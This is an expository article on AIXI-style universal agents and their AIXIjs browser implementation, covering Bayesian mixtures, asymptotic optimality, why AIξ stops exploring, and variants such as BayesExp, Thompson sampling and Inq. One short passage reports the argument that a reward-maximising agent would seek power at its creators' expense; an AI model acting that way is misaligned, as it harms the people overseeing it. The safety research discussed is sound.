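# Running approximate AIXI agents in gridworlds to study exploration failures, wireheading and bad priors

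## Universal agents and why they are run in small worlds

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. The agent starts with almost no knowledge of its surroundings, learns from experience, and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. Marcus Hutter (2000) combined two older theories to build the model in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. Decision theory gives the best action when the agent knows the probabilities of different outcomes, and Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction supplies those probabilities when it doesn't. AIXI needs unlimited computing power, so no computer can run it.

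Computers can run simplified variants of AIXI, though, if the world is small enough. The program AIXIjs runs them in a web browser, in mazes of ten tiles by ten, where a visitor can watch the agents learn or get stuck. John Aslanides (2016) describes the program and his experiments with it in *AIXIJS*, his master's thesis at the Australian National University.

On the *AIXIjs* website, Aslanides poses the question behind the theory roughly like this: what would count as rational behaviour for an agent that had unlimited computing power but could assume next to nothing about its environment? For chess the answer is easy, because a player with unlimited computing power can follow every line of play to its end. An unknown world is harder because the agent has to learn the rules while it plays, and some worlds contain traps, which are states that it can't leave and in which its reward stays low.

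### Actions, percepts and value

The agent and its environment take turns. At step t the agent sends an action aₜ, and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. A policy maps any history to a next action, or to probabilities over actions. An environment maps a history and the latest action to probabilities over the next percept.

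The rules refer to the whole history because the environment has a hidden state, and each percept reveals only part of it. In the AIXIjs maze, the observation is four bits, one for each neighbouring tile, set to 1 if that tile is a wall. Many places in the maze produce the same four bits, but an agent that remembers how it got there can tell a corridor in the north from an identical-looking one in the south.

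Textbook reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward, usually avoids this difficulty by assuming that the current observation contains all the information the agent needs and that the agent can return to any state. The theory of universal agents drops both assumptions, and without the second, a single mistake can be permanent. As Aslanides points out, the theory still makes one large simplification, which is that the agent is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. A real machine would be a physical part of the world it acts on.

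Rewards can keep arriving forever, and their sum may have no finite value, so the theory gives later rewards less weight, which is called discounting. In the most common scheme, each further step of delay multiplies a reward by a fixed factor below 1. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 100 ten steps away counts for about 35 now, and rewards more than 29 steps away make up less than 5 percent of the total value of a constant stream of rewards. The value of a policy, in a given environment and after a given history, is the expected discounted sum of future rewards from following it. The optimal policy is the one with the highest value.

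If the agent knows the environment, finding that policy only requires planning. The agent can use a procedure called expectimax, which builds a tree of every possible sequence of actions and percepts, then works backwards from the tips, averaging over percepts and choosing the best action at each step. The tree grows exponentially with depth. With just two actions and two percepts, a tree twenty steps deep has over a trillion tips. Learning is the separate task of working out which environment the agent is in. Planning and learning can fail independently, which matters when explaining why an agent acted badly in a maze.

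### Learning with a mixture

A universal agent learns by keeping a list of candidate environments, its model class, and a weight w(ν) for each candidate ν. The weights are the agent's degrees of belief. To predict the next percept e, it averages the candidates' predictions:

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e)

Here ν(e) is the probability that candidate ν gives to e, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the Bayesian mixture. When the percept arrives, Bayes' rule tells the agent how to shift its weights:

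w(ν) ← w(ν) · ν(e) / ξ(e)

Candidates that predicted the percept better than the average gain weight, and the others lose it.

Suppose the agent stands on a tile and holds two hypotheses about it, each with weight 0.5. Either the tile is a dispenser, which gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step, or it is empty and never gives a reward. Dispensers and empty tiles look alike in the gridworld of *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017). The agent waits one step and gets no reward. That outcome has probability 0.25 under the dispenser hypothesis and 1 under the empty hypothesis, so its probability under ξ is 0.625. The new weights are 0.5 × 0.25 / 0.625 = 0.2 for the dispenser and 0.8 for the empty tile. A second step without reward lowers the dispenser's weight to about 0.06. A single reward would reduce the empty hypothesis's weight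 to zero, and no later percept could raise it again.

The agent can now also collect a guaranteed 10 per step at another place. It loses no reward by moving there, and it plans six steps ahead without discounting. After two blank steps, waiting on the tile still has the higher expected reward. The chance of a payout on the next step is only about 4 percent, but a payout would prove that the tile is worth 75 per step. After a third blank step, leaving has the higher expected reward, so the agent leaves. This is the right decision given its beliefs. But a real dispenser stays blank three times in a row in one case out of 64, and the agent then settles for 10 per step permanently, because nothing it observes at the other place is evidence about the tile.

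This is consistent with the theorem that makes mixtures attractive. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) gives a version of Hutter's proof that, if the true environment μ is in the model class, the squared errors of the mixture's predictions, summed over all time, have an expected total of at most −ln w(μ). In the example that bound is 0.69, which is very small for a lifetime of predictions. But the theorem only covers predictions of what follows the actions the agent actually takes, so the agent's beliefs about the abandoned tile can stay wrong forever without adding to the total.

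### AIμ, AIξ and AIXI

Three agents recur throughout this literature, and they differ only in what they know at the start.

AIμ is the informed agent, which is given the true environment μ and so only has to plan, not learn. Nobody has such an agent for the real world, but the programmer of a simulated maze wrote μ and can give it to the agent. AIμ then serves as the benchmark for the other agents.

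AIξ has no access to μ, so it plans as if the mixture ξ were the true environment and updates the weights as percepts come in. Its planning tree includes its own future belief updates, so it needs no separate rule for exploring. It explores when it expects the information to gain more reward than it gives up to get it, as the agent on the tile did after its second blank step. Its behaviour depends entirely on the model class, the starting weights (the prior), the discounting and the reward.

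AIXI is AIξ with the largest model class that theorists know how to handle, in essence every environment that a computer program could generate. Each environment ν gets the starting weight 2^−K(ν), where K(ν), its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe starts with about a thousandth of the weight. So AIXI rules out nothing computable, and it leans hard towards simple explanations. (Hutter's original paper used the name AIξ for this universal agent. Later authors use it for the Bayes-optimal agent with any model class.)

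People often call AIXI optimal in a sense that *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes precise: no other agent earns a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. In any particular environment, another agent may do better, sometimes far better. AIXI's optimality is also relative to the prior, which depends on the programming language used to measure program length.

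AIXI cannot be computed, no matter how much time is available. Finding the shortest program for something requires knowing which shorter programs will run forever without an answer, and Turing showed that no general method can determine this. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that for the standard version with an infinite future, no procedure can even produce guesses about AIXI's next action that are sure to eventually become right and stay right. One reason is that no procedure can reliably detect when two actions are exactly equally good, even though either would then do. The other is how the usual definition of value treats environments that may stop producing percepts. Leike and Hutter fixed both problems by changing that definition and accepting an agent that comes within a small margin ε of the best value. A procedure can approximate this agent in the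 limit, but without signalling when the approximation has become good.

Hutter had already described a version with fixed limits on time and program length. It has to consider every program up to the chosen length, and at 100 bits there are more than 10^30 of them. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the computer this would take as finite but impossibly large. To run such an agent in practice, researchers have to shrink the model class to one a laptop can enumerate and sample the planning tree instead of searching all of it.

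### What safety researchers want from them

In *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) defended using an agent that nobody can build for safety research, comparing this to working out the physics of spaceflight before there were rockets. Testing and formal verification require an existing system, but researchers can use a fully specified mathematical agent to study in advance what a whole class of systems would do. They considered AIXI the first model of general intelligence specified completely enough for this. They conceded that some experts doubt whether approximating AIXI leads anywhere near human-level AI, and they based their argument on variants that a finite machine could in principle run rather than on the original, uncomputable AIXI.

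Safety worries are easy to state for AIXI. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions the argument that AIXI's drive for reward would lead it to seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose to give it. The online essay *the aixi perspective on ai safety* argues that it is very hard to fool oneself into thinking AIXI is friendly, because it pursues only an explicit reward signal.

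For experiments, the larger attraction of these agents is that they have no hidden mechanism. Their objective, prior and planner are written explicitly, so when an agent fails, researchers can change each one separately to see which change fixes the failure. For example, if the agent that walked away from the dispenser gives the dispenser hypothesis a starting weight of 0.9 instead of 0.5, it waits for five blank steps before leaving, which cuts the risk of abandoning a real dispenser from one in 64 to about one in a thousand. If the prior is unchanged but the agent plans thirteen steps ahead instead of six, it stays for a fourth try. Nobody can do this so cleanly with a large neural network, because its beliefs and aims, if those are the right words, came out of training and are encoded somewhere in billions of numbers.

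The same openness limits what we can learn from the agents. A commenter on the essay objects that AIXI does not capture inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system pursues the objective its designers trained it on. An AIXI-style agent pursues its stated objective by definition, so experiments with it can show what goes wrong when a capable agent faithfully maximises a given reward under a given prior, but not whether training produces such an agent.

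### What was missing before 2016

By 2016 theorists had proved many results about AIXI, including some that revealed flaws, and had proposed several variants meant to fix them. Almost all of this work concerned the limit of infinite time. Such results leave open what an agent does in its first two hundred steps, and whether a theoretical flaw shows up in a world that nobody designed to expose it.

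Aslanides and colleagues knew of only one earlier set of non-trivial experiments on AIXI, and none on its variants. In that earlier work, Veness and colleagues built the first practical approximation of AIXI and ran it on nine small problems, including noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a version of Pac-Man in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. Another of the nine, a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese, has the same four-bit observations and the same penalties for steps and collisions as the later AIXIjs gridworld. Given enough experience and planning time, the agent came close to the best possible score on eight of the problems. In the cheese maze, it needed half a second of planning per move.

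That experiment tested competence but did not show how an AIXI-like agent explores, because the program overrode the agent's choices with random moves while it was learning. In the cheese maze, the rate of random moves started at 99.9 percent and declined slowly. By step 2,500, when the agent had seen enough to play nearly optimally, more than three in four moves were still random. That much random movement will lead an agent to the cheese even if its own reasoning never would.

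AIXIjs removed random moves from its Bayesian agents and ran AIξ and several of its variants in the same maze. But shrinking the agents to run in a browser made their bad decisions harder to interpret. A bad decision may come from the theory, in which case it is a warning about ideal agents in general, or it may come from a planner that looked six steps ahead when the reward was seven steps away. Every run has this ambiguity, which raises the question of what we can learn from watching an approximate universal agent in a 10-by-10 maze.

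## What has been proved about AIXI and its variants

Theory can help distinguish whether a bad decision in a maze comes from the ideal agent or its approximation. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIξ can stop exploring too early even with unlimited computing power, and over the next decade he and others designed variants that explore more. Aslanides built AIXIjs partly to illustrate the differences between these agents.

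### What "optimal" can mean in an unknown world

No agent can act perfectly from the first step in a world it still has to learn. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) examines eight definitions of optimality and keeps only one.

Most other optimality criteria are too weak, too strong or too dependent on the prior. Pareto optimality, for example, requires only that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every policy is Pareto optimal when the class contains all computable environments. This is because, for any policy, some environments give a reward of 1 forever if the agent makes that policy's choice at a certain moment and 0 forever if it doesn't, so no other policy can match it in every environment. Bayes optimality, which AIξ has by definition, depends on the prior, and a bad enough prior can make AIXI follow almost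 any policy.

Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the true environment. Researchers usually want regret to grow more slowly than time, so that the average loss per step approaches zero. No agent can guarantee this if the environment may contain traps. Suppose that in one world, taking action α first leads to a reward of 0 forever and taking β first leads to a reward of 1 forever, while a second world swaps the two. Whatever the agent does first, it loses 1 per step forever in one of these worlds.

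The definition that remains is asymptotic optimality. Call the history at step t hₜ, and scale rewards and values to lie between 0 and 1. Let V*(hₜ) be the highest value that any policy could still achieve from that point in the true environment, and Vπ(hₜ) the value that the agent's own policy π will achieve. The gap between them is

dₜ = V*(hₜ) − Vπ(hₜ)

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two versions of asymptotic optimality. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the gap dₜ goes to 0 as t goes to infinity. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the average gap (d₁ + … + dₙ)/n goes to 0 as n goes to infinity. When chance is involved, the convergence must happen with probability 1. A weakly optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of time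 they take up shrinks to zero.

A third version, optimality in mean, requires the expected value of dₜ to go to 0. This also allows serious mistakes to continue forever, but the chance of one at step t must go to 0 as t grows. Neither this version nor the weak one implies the other.

All of these definitions measure the gap from the agent's current situation. If the agent has walked into a trap where every action is equally bad, the gap is 0 and the agent counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter thought this unavoidable for learning in worlds with traps. The definition even pushes agents towards traps, since an agent that must learn the best policy has to check whether a suspicious-looking place contains a treasure.

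### The effective horizon

The effective horizon is the number of steps ahead that matter to a discounting agent. Let Γₜ be the sum of the discount weights from step t onwards. For a tolerance ε, the effective horizon is the smallest number of steps k that leaves at most a share ε of that weight still to come:

Hₜ(ε) = min { k : Γₜ₊ₖ / Γₜ ≤ ε }

An agent that ignores everything beyond this horizon misjudges the value of a policy by at most ε. For ε = 0.05, the horizon is 29 steps with a discount factor of 0.9 and 299 steps with a factor of 0.99. These horizons stay the same for the agent's whole life, but with some other discounting schemes the horizon grows as the agent ages. If the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k+1)), the horizon at step t for the same ε is 19t steps, so at step 1,000 the agent looks 19,000 steps ahead.

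The horizon determines how much exploration an agent needs. Suppose one action gives a small steady reward, and another leads down a long path with no reward along the way. There is no reward at the end either at first, but a large one may appear there at some unknown step. An agent that turns back halfway learns nothing about the end, and one that walked the path at step 100 doesn't know whether the reward has appeared since. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore has to explore infinitely often, each time for a whole effective horizon.

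When an agent's horizon at time t is 19t, each thorough exploration takes a period comparable to its whole life so far, so exploration never shrinks to a negligible share of its time. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal under the discounting that gives this horizon.

### Why AIξ stops exploring

If the true environment is in AIξ's model class, the agent's estimate of the value of the policy it is following converges to the true value with probability 1. Researchers call this on-policy value convergence. Like the bound on prediction errors, this result covers only what the agent does, so a mistaken belief about another policy can last forever.

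Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was nevertheless weakly asymptotically optimal. Orseau's result refuted this, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a short proof.

In an environment μ with two actions, staying always gives a reward of 1/2, while exploring sends the agent down a corridor with no reward. A corridor entered at step t is long enough to contain all but a fraction 1/t of the agent's discounted future. If AIξ entered such corridors infinitely often, the true value of its policy at each entry would be at most 1/t, which shrinks towards 0. By on-policy convergence, its own estimate of that value would also have to shrink towards 0.

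But AIξ always has the option of staying. The environment μ is deterministic and has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight never falls below its starting weight w(μ). Staying forever is worth 1/2 in μ, and therefore at least w(μ)/2 according to the mixture. AIξ follows the plan with the highest estimated value, so its estimate can't fall below w(μ)/2. This contradicts the previous step, so AIξ enters the corridor only finitely often. If w(μ) is 0.01, staying has an estimated value of at least 0.005, while any corridor the agent enters after step 200 has a true value below that, so the agent stays for good once its estimates are accurate enough.

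A second environment matches μ until the agent has stopped exploring, but from then on the exploring action leads to the full reward of 1. AIξ has seen the same history in both environments, so it acts the same way. It collects 1/2 per step when 1 is available, and the gap stays at 1/2 forever.

Orseau called this the good enough effect. It can occur without bad luck, unlike the case of the agent that abandoned a real dispenser after three blank steps. It also doesn't depend on a badly chosen prior, because the theorem covers every prior that gives some weight to all computable environments. At each step, AIξ weighs what it might learn against the reward it would give up by taking the corridor, and it decides correctly given its beliefs.

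The proof relies on a world that changes after the agent has stopped exploring, whereas the dispensers in the standard AIXIjs gridworld stay where they are. An agent that gets stuck there is therefore not an example of Orseau's construction, though it may get stuck for the same reason, that further exploration no longer seems worthwhile. However, Hutter showed that AIξ is strongly asymptotically optimal in finite worlds where it observes the full state and can always return to any state, if its effective horizon keeps growing. This guarantee fails if the horizon is fixed, as it is under ordinary discounting.

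Another of Hutter's theorems shows that AIξ acts almost optimally if it takes over after some other policy has explored the environment thoroughly enough. So AIξ learns correctly from good data, and its only failure is not collecting enough of it. Most of the variants try to fix this by changing how AIξ explores, without changing how it learns.

### Random bursts and the MDL agent

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments under a computable discount function.

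In their example, the action "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop making long runs of "down", since each one noticeably lowers its value. In another environment, identical until that point, a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 at every later step. The policy never makes that run, so it never unlocks the reward, and its value stays at least 1/4 below the best possible.

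Lattimore and Hutter also proved that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal in this class. For any such policy, there is an environment that computes the policy's next action and gives a reward of 1 for any other action. This environment is about as complicated as the agent, and they doubted that the real world is so adversarial.

Their own agent works as follows:

1. List all deterministic computable environments in a fixed order.
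2. At each step, find the first environment on the list that agrees with the whole history, and take the action that would be best in it.
3. At step t, with probability 1/t, start a burst of random actions that lasts log t steps.

The agent drops an environment as soon as one of that environment's predictions is wrong, and it never drops the true one, so the environment it acts on eventually stops changing. If the agent still did worse than optimal by acting on that environment, a random burst would eventually happen to follow the truly best actions for a whole horizon and expose a wrong prediction. Lattimore and Hutter proved that, with geometric discounting (a fixed factor per step), this agent is weakly asymptotically optimal with probability 1 in all deterministic computable environments.

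This argument requires the agent to run for a very long time. With two actions and a horizon of 29 steps, a single burst becomes long enough only after about four trillion steps, and then only about one burst in a billion consists entirely of the right actions.

The MDL agent in AIXIjs also acts on one simple hypothesis. MDL stands for minimum description length, the principle of preferring the hypothesis that gives the shortest account of the data. The agent is meant to correct a different weakness of AIξ, which gives complicated environments as much weight as simple ones when it uses a small model class with a uniform prior. The MDL agent tests the simplest environment first.

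In its strict form, the agent acts on the simplest environment that the history has not contradicted. This works when environments are deterministic, because one wrong prediction is enough to reject an environment, but it can fail badly when percepts involve chance. Suppose the simplest hypothesis puts a dispenser with a payout probability of 0.75 on the first tile, but the tile is actually empty. Each step without a payout has probability 0.25 under this hypothesis, so no finite run of such steps rules it out, and the agent waits there forever.

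Aslanides and colleagues give a regularised form that avoids this by trading simplicity against fit. The agent acts on the environment σ that minimises the expression in brackets:

σ = argmin over ν of [ K(ν) − λ Σ log ν(eₖ) ]

K(ν) is the complexity of environment ν, the sum adds up the log probabilities that ν gave to the percepts so far, and λ sets how much weight that sum gets. Suppose that λ is 1, logarithms are in base 2, and the empty-tile hypothesis takes five more bits to describe than the dispenser hypothesis. Each blank step adds 2 bits to the dispenser hypothesis's score and nothing to the empty-tile hypothesis's score. After two blank steps the dispenser hypothesis still has the lower score by one bit, but after the third it has the higher score, so the agent leaves.

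Neither form includes the random bursts that the optimality proof needs. An agent can only reject hypotheses that its own actions test, so Aslanides and colleagues' statement that the agent's chosen environment converges to the true one if the class contains it is too strong in general. If the regularised agent leaves a real dispenser after three unlucky steps, it has no more reason to come back than AIξ has.

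### Agents that seek knowledge

Random actions are a slow way to learn. Orseau and his co-authors designed agents whose utility comes from information instead of reward, so that the Bayesian planner itself looks for the most informative actions. These knowledge-seeking agents have the same mixture and the same planner as AIξ. Only the utility u that they maximise is different. With ξ(e) for the probability that the mixture gave to the latest percept e, the three versions in AIXIjs are:

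- Square: u(e) = −ξ(e)
- Shannon: u(e) = −log₂ ξ(e)
- Kullback-Leibler: u(e) = Ent(w before e) − Ent(w after e)

Ent(w) is the entropy of the agent's weights, −Σ w(ν) log₂ w(ν), which measures in bits how uncertain the agent is about which environment it is in. The Square and Shannon agents gain utility from percepts to which they assigned low probability. The Kullback-Leibler agent gains utility when a percept makes it more certain about its environment.

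In deterministic worlds, the last two agents agree about which plan is best. If each candidate environment predicts a single percept, the agent can be surprised only if it was unsure which environment it was in, and each bit of surprise removes a bit of that uncertainty. This doesn't hold in random worlds, because an agent can know everything about a random process and still be unable to predict its next outcome.

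Suppose a tile emits one of 1,024 symbols at each step, all equally likely, and the agent already knows this. Every environment with any weight left gives each symbol a probability of 1/1,024, so ξ does too. The Shannon agent's utility is −log₂(1/1,024), or 10 bits, and it expects the same at every later step. Finding out whether an unexplored tile is a wall gives it at most 1 bit if the two possibilities are equally likely, and only once per tile. The Square agent expects −1/1,024 per step on the random tile, while a fully predictable percept would give it −1. Its utility can never exceed 0, so the random tile is close to the best possible for it too.

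Bayes' rule multiplies each of the Kullback-Leibler agent's weights by ν(e)/ξ(e). On this tile that ratio is 1 for every remaining environment and every symbol, so the weights and their entropy don't change, and the agent's expected utility is 0.

The agent would still examine the tile if it didn't know what the tile was. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.5 to the random source and 0.5 to the hypothesis that the tile always emits the same particular symbol. It then expects to gain about 0.99 bits of information from the first step and almost none after that, because one symbol leaves it nearly certain which hypothesis is true.

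A single percept can also give this agent negative utility. Suppose it is 90 percent sure that a tile is a dispenser with a payout probability of 0.75, and assigns the other 10 percent to the tile being empty. If it then sees a step without a payout, its confidence in the dispenser falls to 69 percent. This makes it more uncertain, so its utility is about −0.42 bits. Its expected utility is never negative, though, because evidence reduces uncertainty on average.

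Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2013 that an information-seeking agent of this kind eventually predicts correctly even the results of actions it doesn't take, which AIξ may never do. But the agent ignores reward, so it has to be combined with a reward-seeking agent to be useful for a task.

### BayesExp and Thompson sampling

Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, from 2013, makes that combination using thresholds εₜ that decline towards 0. At each decision point, the agent calculates how much information it expects the best information-seeking plan to yield within the effective horizon Hₜ(εₜ). If this is more than εₜ, it follows the Kullback-Leibler agent's plan for the whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one step as AIξ would and checks again. The declining threshold prevents the good enough effect, because the agent eventually investigates even small remaining uncertainties, whether or not doing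 so seems likely to increase its reward.

Lattimore proved that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in any countable class of environments that contains the true one, including stochastic environments. The theorem requires that the effective horizon not shrink over time and that Hₜ(εₜ)/εₜ grow more slowly than t. Roughly, if the agent has limited information to gain and each exploration phase is expected to yield at least εₜ, there can be only about 1/εₜ phases. Each takes Hₜ(εₜ) steps, so the second condition ensures that the total time spent exploring becomes negligible. A suitable schedule for εₜ exists whenever the horizon grows more slowly than time, as it does under geometric discounting.

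Thompson sampling needs no separate measure of information. William Thompson proposed it in 1933 for problems that resemble choosing between slot machines, and Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) adapted it to universal agents in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*. The agent draws one environment at random, with probabilities equal to its current weights. It acts as if that environment were the true one for a full effective horizon Hₜ(εₜ), then draws again.

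The abandoned dispenser shows how this helps. After three blank steps, the dispenser hypothesis has a weight of 1/65, and AIξ leaves and never returns. A Thompson sampler that leaves will still draw that hypothesis once in 65 draws on average, and then it goes back and waits on the tile for a full horizon. Nothing it sees elsewhere lowers the weight, so it is certain to return eventually. But if it draws a hypothesis only every six steps, it goes back after nearly 400 steps on average.

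Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for every environment in a countable class, with no condition on how fast the horizon grows. The reason is fairly intuitive when everything is deterministic. Some environments the agent might draw predict more reward than is possible in the true one, and they lose weight when the agent acts on them and receives less than predicted. Others predict too little, and they lose weight when the agent draws a better hypothesis and receives more than they predicted. The remaining environments have best policies that also work well in the true one. In stochastic environments, bad luck is hard to distinguish from a bad hypothesis, so the general proof uses a different, more statistical argument.

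The method is not strongly optimal. Leike and colleagues describe a class of environments in which a side path may open at any time, so the agent has to keep testing it. In the environment where the path never opens, turning back after the first step would always be better, but the agent is already committed to a second, useless step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's value therefore falls short of the optimal value by at least 0.045 infinitely often.

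"Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments" (2016) left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal. A year later, Aslanides and colleagues described it as weakly asymptotically optimal, and other authors have repeated this. But the theorem they cite establishes asymptotic optimality in mean, which doesn't imply weak asymptotic optimality.

### Inq

In 2016 it was still unknown whether any agent could be strongly optimal in all computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter had ruled out only deterministic policies, and their proof relies on there being a definite last time that the policy explores at length. A policy that explores at random need not have a last time. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, the probability goes to 0, but the agent still explores infinitely often. It would explore about six times in its first 200 steps and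 about 14 times in its first million.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, showed that a more careful version of this idea succeeds. Their agent is called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. It considers "expeditions", which are plans of m steps that maximise expected information gain, for every length m. It also considers continuing expeditions that began k steps ago. At each step, the probability that it takes the next action of a given expedition is the smaller of two numbers:

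min { 1/(m²(m+1)), η × expected information gain }

The designer chooses the constant η. The first number keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1, and the second makes the agent explore more when it has more to learn. With the remaining probability, Inq acts as AIξ would. Unlike BayesExp and Thompson sampling, Inq never commits to a long exploration, and decides again at each step whether to continue.

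Cohen and colleagues proved that Inq's gap dₜ goes to 0 with probability 1 in every computable environment, including stochastic ones. The theorem requires the true environment to be in the model class, the prior to have finite entropy, and the effective horizon to stay bounded. Cohen and colleagues ensure finite entropy by penalising complexity slightly more heavily than AIXI does, and geometric discounting keeps the horizon bounded.

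Because the entropy is finite, the agent can expect to gain only a finite amount of information, so its probability of exploring falls toward zero and exploration stops reducing its reward. But the agent always has some chance of completing an expedition that it could still learn from. Expeditions are therefore part of its policy, and a Bayesian agent's predictions about what happens under its own policy always become accurate. In the limit, it has little uncertainty about the result of any course of action within its horizon, so it can choose the best one.

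Cohen and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that no agent can achieve this with an unbounded horizon. They also note that every strongly optimal agent for the class of all computable environments is incomputable, including Inq. For a finite class, such as a list of possible mazes, a program can in principle run Inq exactly, and the theorem still holds.

### The first 200 steps

These guarantees hold only in the limit as time goes to infinity. None includes a convergence rate, and Leike and colleagues think one is probably impossible for such broad classes of environments. Two agents could behave identically for a million steps and still differ in whether they are asymptotically optimal, because asymptotic optimality disregards how well an agent does over any finite period.

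Many AIXIjs runs last about 200 steps, and on that scale the mechanisms behind the theorems may hardly operate. Cohen and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 in their AIXIjs runs. If BayesExp used this factor with a threshold of εₜ = 1/√t, which satisfies Lattimore's conditions, an exploration phase that began at step 200 would last 264 steps, longer than the whole run up to then. Inq, by contrast, is very unlikely to complete even a six-step expedition through random exploration alone. It would have to pick the right action six times in a row, each time with a probability of at most 1/252, so its chance of success would be at most about 1 in 250 trillion per attempt.

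An agent with the better guarantee can also do much worse at first, as an example by Leike and colleagues shows. An agent faces 101 slot machines. The first always pays 0.999. One of the other 100 always pays 1 and the rest pay nothing, but the agent doesn't know which one pays. With a discount factor of 0.99, AIξ plays the first machine forever, so it is not asymptotically optimal. Over 100 steps, it earns 0.1 less than it would by always playing the best machine. Thompson sampling tries the other machines one after another until it finds the best, and earns about 50 less.

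## How AIXIjs turns incomputable agents into running programs

The agents in these theorems consider every computable environment and plan for the whole future. To run them in a browser, John Aslanides replaced the environments with a short list of mazes and the planning with a few hundred simulated walks of a few steps each. Any detail of these replacements can change what an agent does.

### The program

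AIXIjs is about 6,000 lines of JavaScript. Aslanides wrote most of it in 2016, and Sean Lamont wrote many of the visualisations. The user's browser downloads less than two megabytes and does all the computing, so nobody has to install anything or run a server. The user picks a demo, changes settings such as the size of the maze, and starts the run. Graphs show the average reward, the information gained and the share of the maze explored. Afterwards the user can replay the run step by step, with the agent's beliefs drawn over the maze.

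The dispenser and the planner both involve chance, so a single run is weak evidence. Aslanides's published code therefore includes a function that repeats a run as often as the user wants, for several agents in turn, and saves the results to a file. In his own experiments, he usually averages the results over 50 runs.

The program keeps agents, environments, models and planners in separate modules. The code for AIξ and the knowledge-seeking agents differs by one line, which in principle makes comparisons between them clean. JavaScript is a risky language for such work because its functions accept missing values without raising an error, so a small bug can spread far before anyone notices. Aslanides wrote automated tests to reduce this risk.

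### The gridworld

The main environment is an N by N grid, usually ten by ten, with four types of tile. The agent starts in the top left corner and can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. It observes only four bits, which show whether there is a wall in each of the four directions. The outer edge of the grid counts as a wall.

| Tile | Effect on the agent | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
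| Empty | Can enter and leave | −1 |
| Wall | Cannot enter | −10 for trying |
| Dispenser | Can enter and leave | 100 with probability θ, otherwise −1 |
| Trap | Can enter but never leave | The wall penalty, at every step |

Aslanides and colleagues used these rewards in 2017, in a description of the gridworld that left out traps. In his thesis, Aslanides set the trap penalty at 5 per step.

A dispenser with θ = 0.75, the standard value, gives an average reward of 74.75 per step to an agent that stays on it. But it looks like an empty tile, so the agent can identify it only by standing on it until it dispenses a reward. A trap also looks like an empty tile until the agent steps on it. Movement and observations are deterministic, so only the dispenser's rewards are random.

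For the demos, the program can generate a new maze by choosing each tile's type at random, with empty tiles most likely and walls next most likely. It then checks that a path leads from the start to the best dispenser. For most experiments, Aslanides used one fixed maze with a single dispenser in an out-of-the-way corner.

### The location model

Aslanides wanted the agent to solve a maze within about a hundred steps, so that the demos would be worth watching. This ruled out context tree weighting, the general-purpose prediction method in Veness and colleagues' earlier program, because it learns too slowly. The method has no built-in knowledge of mazes, and predicts the next bit of experience from the bits before it by averaging over many possible rules for how much of the past matters.

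The most natural alternative, listing every possible maze and giving each one a weight, would take too much memory. Even with only two types of tile, a 6-by-6 grid has 2^36 possible layouts, or about 69 billion. A laptop with eight gigabytes of memory has about 64 billion bits, less than one per maze. Aslanides also tried keeping only a random selection of the mazes, but the demos were still slow, and each observation ruled out so many mazes at once that there was little to watch.

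He then tried an agent that knew the maze but not its own starting position. It worked out where it was within a few steps and then had nothing left to learn. If the dispenser was then beyond its planning horizon, the agent never found it.

He settled on the location model, in which the agent knows the layout of the maze and the value of θ, and is unsure only which tile holds the dispenser. Each open tile is one hypothesis, so there are at most N² hypotheses, or 100 in the standard grid. All start with equal weight. The program represents each hypothesis as a complete gridworld with the dispenser on a different tile. When the agent acts, the program takes the same action in every copy, calculates how probable the actual percept was in each, and adjusts the weights by Bayes' rule.

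Each time the agent steps on a tile and gets no reward, the unvisited tiles become more likely to contain the source of reward, so the agent has a reason to go deeper into the maze. After a single reward, it has nothing more to learn about this world.

The model is easy to display because the program can colour each tile by its weight. Its main limitation is that it scales badly with the number of dispensers. A maze with 70 open tiles gives 70 hypotheses for one dispenser, 2,415 for two and 54,740 for three. The model also gives the agent a perfect map from the start, which removes much of the point of having a maze.

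### The Dirichlet model

In the second model, the agent has to discover the map as well. The program avoids the explosion in the number of mazes by treating each tile separately. It never stores a weight for a whole maze, only four numbers per tile, which count the evidence that the tile is empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. The estimated probability of each type is its share of the total count:

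P(type k) = αₖ / (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄)

The name comes from the Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a set of probabilities. To update it, the agent only has to add 1 to the count for whatever it has observed.

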